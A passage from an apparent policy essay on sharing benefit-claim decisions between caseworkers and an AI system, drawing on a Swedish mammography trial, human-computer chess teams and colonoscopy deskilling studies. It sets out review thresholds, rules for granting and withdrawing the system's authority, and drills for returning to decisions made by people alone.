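Radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and false alarms did not rise significantly. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That rules out a rise of 20 per cent or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but it doesn't establish a fall.

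Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, so the 76 extra cancers raise it even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. There were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have made the women ill, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

MASAI demonstrates augmentation and a large saving of labour, but it can't demonstrate synergy because it had no group in which AI decided alone. Its division of work resembles the office's plan to spend more time on difficult files. However, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, while the office would send out 600 decisions a week unread. The Swedish results don't support sending out decisions that nobody has read.

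The interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the trial, and they apply to a version of the software from the enrollment period. A hospital that waits for evidence this good will usually get results for an older version than the one on sale.

### When the system improves

Suppose a new model gets 970 of the office's 1,000 applications right, while caseworkers alone still get 800. If their errors are independent, only the system is right in 194 files and only the caseworker is right in 24. If caseworkers accept the system's answer in 90 per cent of those 194 files, they overturn about 19 correct answers, so they must correct more than 19 of the system's 30 errors to improve on its accuracy. If they accept it in 85 per cent, they overturn about 29. They can correct at most 24 errors, so they can't improve on the system alone.

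The JAMA essay warned about this situation for doctors who correct AI. People may still do better on one type of file without the average showing it. If all 30 of the system's errors fell among the 100 disputed households, the system would get 70 of those right and the caseworkers 72. But leaving those files with the caseworkers would gain the office only two more right decisions a week.

### What happened to human-computer chess teams

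Chess is the best-known case of a human-machine partnership that worked and then stopped working. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, had asked what would happen if people and machines "played as partners". *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010), quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, describes a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing the machines, and concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a worse process.

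The measured advantage was less clear than this story suggests. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances by such teams in eight tournaments from 2005 to 2008 with performances by computers alone, using a later and stronger program to analyse the moves. Teams had 85 of the 100 best scores for matching that program's top choice, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

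In February 2010 the mathematician Chow (2010) wrote in *AI in Chess/Kasparov* that the amount a human can contribute "keeps shrinking". According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the person's main contribution had been to decide which program to trust when programs disagreed, until engines became so strong that this no longer helped. When engines of different designs later made the choice worthwhile again, a program made it instead of a person.

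The comparison with chess applies best to judging a complete file. It also gives reason to doubt that people will always keep the supervising role, because supervising was their last useful role in chess, and software took that over too. Licklider expected his partnership to be temporary for much the same reason.

Benefits work differs from chess in ways that may lengthen the stage. Everything that matters in a chess position is on the board, and the result is known within hours. A benefits file may not show that an applicant's partner moved out last week, and a caseworker who phones to ask adds that information. An AI agent could make that call too, so this advantage may not last. But unlike a chess player, an applicant who loses her income may be owed an explanation from whoever made the decision.

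### Whether people lose the skill

An office that may need its caseworkers to take over again has to know whether they still can. The most discussed evidence, from 2025, comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

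Critics doubt that AI caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also questions whether people with more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that the patients differed between the two periods and that the number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly.

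In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another reading. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to the others. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve what people need when the tool is absent or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that their own work was hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

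A later Norwegian study did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of procedures before and 27.2 per cent after. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, which was not a significant change once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The study is reassuring but small, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

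Experiments on people learning a task are less reassuring. In a 585-person experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants who had AI help with fraction problems did better while they had it, but worse than the control group once it was removed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse afterwards, though weaker solvers may have asked more often. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a review of this research, cautions that such results don't establish lasting loss of skill and cites one study that found benefits from AI with no later decline.

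The evidence is too weak to conclude that an office's experienced caseworkers will get worse at deciding claims. The risk may be greater for new recruits, who could spend years approving the system's decisions without learning to decide a claim themselves.

Keeping caseworkers in practice need not take much extra time. Under the office's plan, they already spend 15 minutes on each of 100 sampled regular-wage files, as long as an unaided decision takes. They could decide 20 of these each week before opening the system's answer. According to Margondai and colleagues, automation in aviation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Caseworkers should therefore practise whole decisions, including which document to request, and not just the arithmetic.

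The office can also use these files to measure unaided skill separately from performance with AI, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. This is slow, however, because the office would need roughly 670 files from each period, or 33 weeks' worth, to have a good chance of noticing a fall from 84 to 78 per cent, about the size of the Polish drop.

### Rules for changing the arrangement

The office should review the whole arrangement every six months, which is long enough to collect 400 seeded errors. The system's authority to decide each type of claim should expire on the review date unless the office renews it. If it continued by default, a busy manager could extend it for years by postponing the review.

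Some events should trigger a review before the scheduled date. The Mondaq article suggests a review after any material change in the model, data, purpose or level of autonomy. For this office, a new benefit rule or a sudden rise in one type of application should also trigger one.

The office should set its thresholds before it sees any results, so that nobody can adjust them to fit. It should also require more evidence for giving the system authority than for withdrawing it, because a mistaken withdrawal mainly takes up staff time and reduces accuracy somewhat, and the office can reverse it within days. The thresholds below are invented.

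| Change | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Give the system a new type of claim | It does better than caseworkers on the same files, with errors weighted by harm, and the 95 per cent interval for its lead excludes zero | The head of the office, with staff representatives' agreement, after answering the applicants' panel |
| Install a new version | It runs silently beside the old one for four weeks, and reviewers check every file on which the two disagree | The manager responsible for the system |
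| Stop the system deciding regular-wage claims | Eight or more errors in the weekly sample of 100 | The same manager, alone, that day |
| Stop reviews that were meant to add accuracy | Overrides are wrong more often than right at two reviews in a row | The head of the office, with the same agreement and answers |

The threshold is set at eight errors because the system usually makes about three errors in every 100 regular-wage claims. At that rate, chance alone would produce eight or more errors in the weekly sample about once every two years. If the error rate rose to 10 per cent, the sample would reach the threshold in about four weeks out of five.

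Small improvements are much harder to confirm. Suppose a new model gets 75 per cent of disputed households right and caseworkers get 72. To have a good chance of telling that lead from luck, the office would need around 3,400 files assessed by both. At 100 such files a week, this would take about eight months, and the provider may well have replaced the model by then. The office should therefore move work between caseworkers and the model only when one has a large lead, and its contract should let it keep using a tested version for at least as long as a test takes.

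### A way back to human operation

The simplest way to recover from a bad update is to restore the previous version, so the provider should keep it available. That doesn't help if a cyberattack takes down the whole system, a risk that the computer scientist Catherine Menon raised in comments to the Science Media Centre. In that case, the office needs people who can decide claims by hand.

The staff agreement guarantees 200 caseworker hours a week, enough to decide 800 claims unaided at 15 minutes each. A two-week failure would still leave 400 applicants waiting, so the office needs a rule about who goes first, such as people with no other income. If the office had kept only one caseworker for 30 hours a week, it could decide only 120 claims a week, too few to keep its promise to return to human operation.

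The office should test this by turning the system off for one ordinary day every three months. Caseworkers would decide about 160 of the day's 200 applications and find out which forms, passwords and phone numbers exist only inside the system. Their unaided decisions would also add to the record of their skill.

### Who should decide

Everyone close to these decisions has a stake in the result. The provider wants to sell more automation, the treasury wants savings, and caseworkers may want to keep files that the system now handles better. An independent auditor should therefore choose the test files and oversee the scoring. The provider should supply records and explanations but have no vote. If staff representatives refuse a change that the evidence strongly supports, the arbitrator in their agreement can review the error figures and settle the dispute.

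After the applicants' panel has given its view in public, elected politicians should decide how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful awards, and how much accuracy to give up so that a person makes the decision. Suppose they keep caseworkers in charge after the system reaches 97 per cent accuracy. If the caseworkers yield to correct answers 85 per cent of the time and catch half of the errors they could catch, the office gets about 953 decisions right a week instead of 970. Before they vote, the politicians should know that keeping caseworkers in charge would mean about 17 more errors a week.
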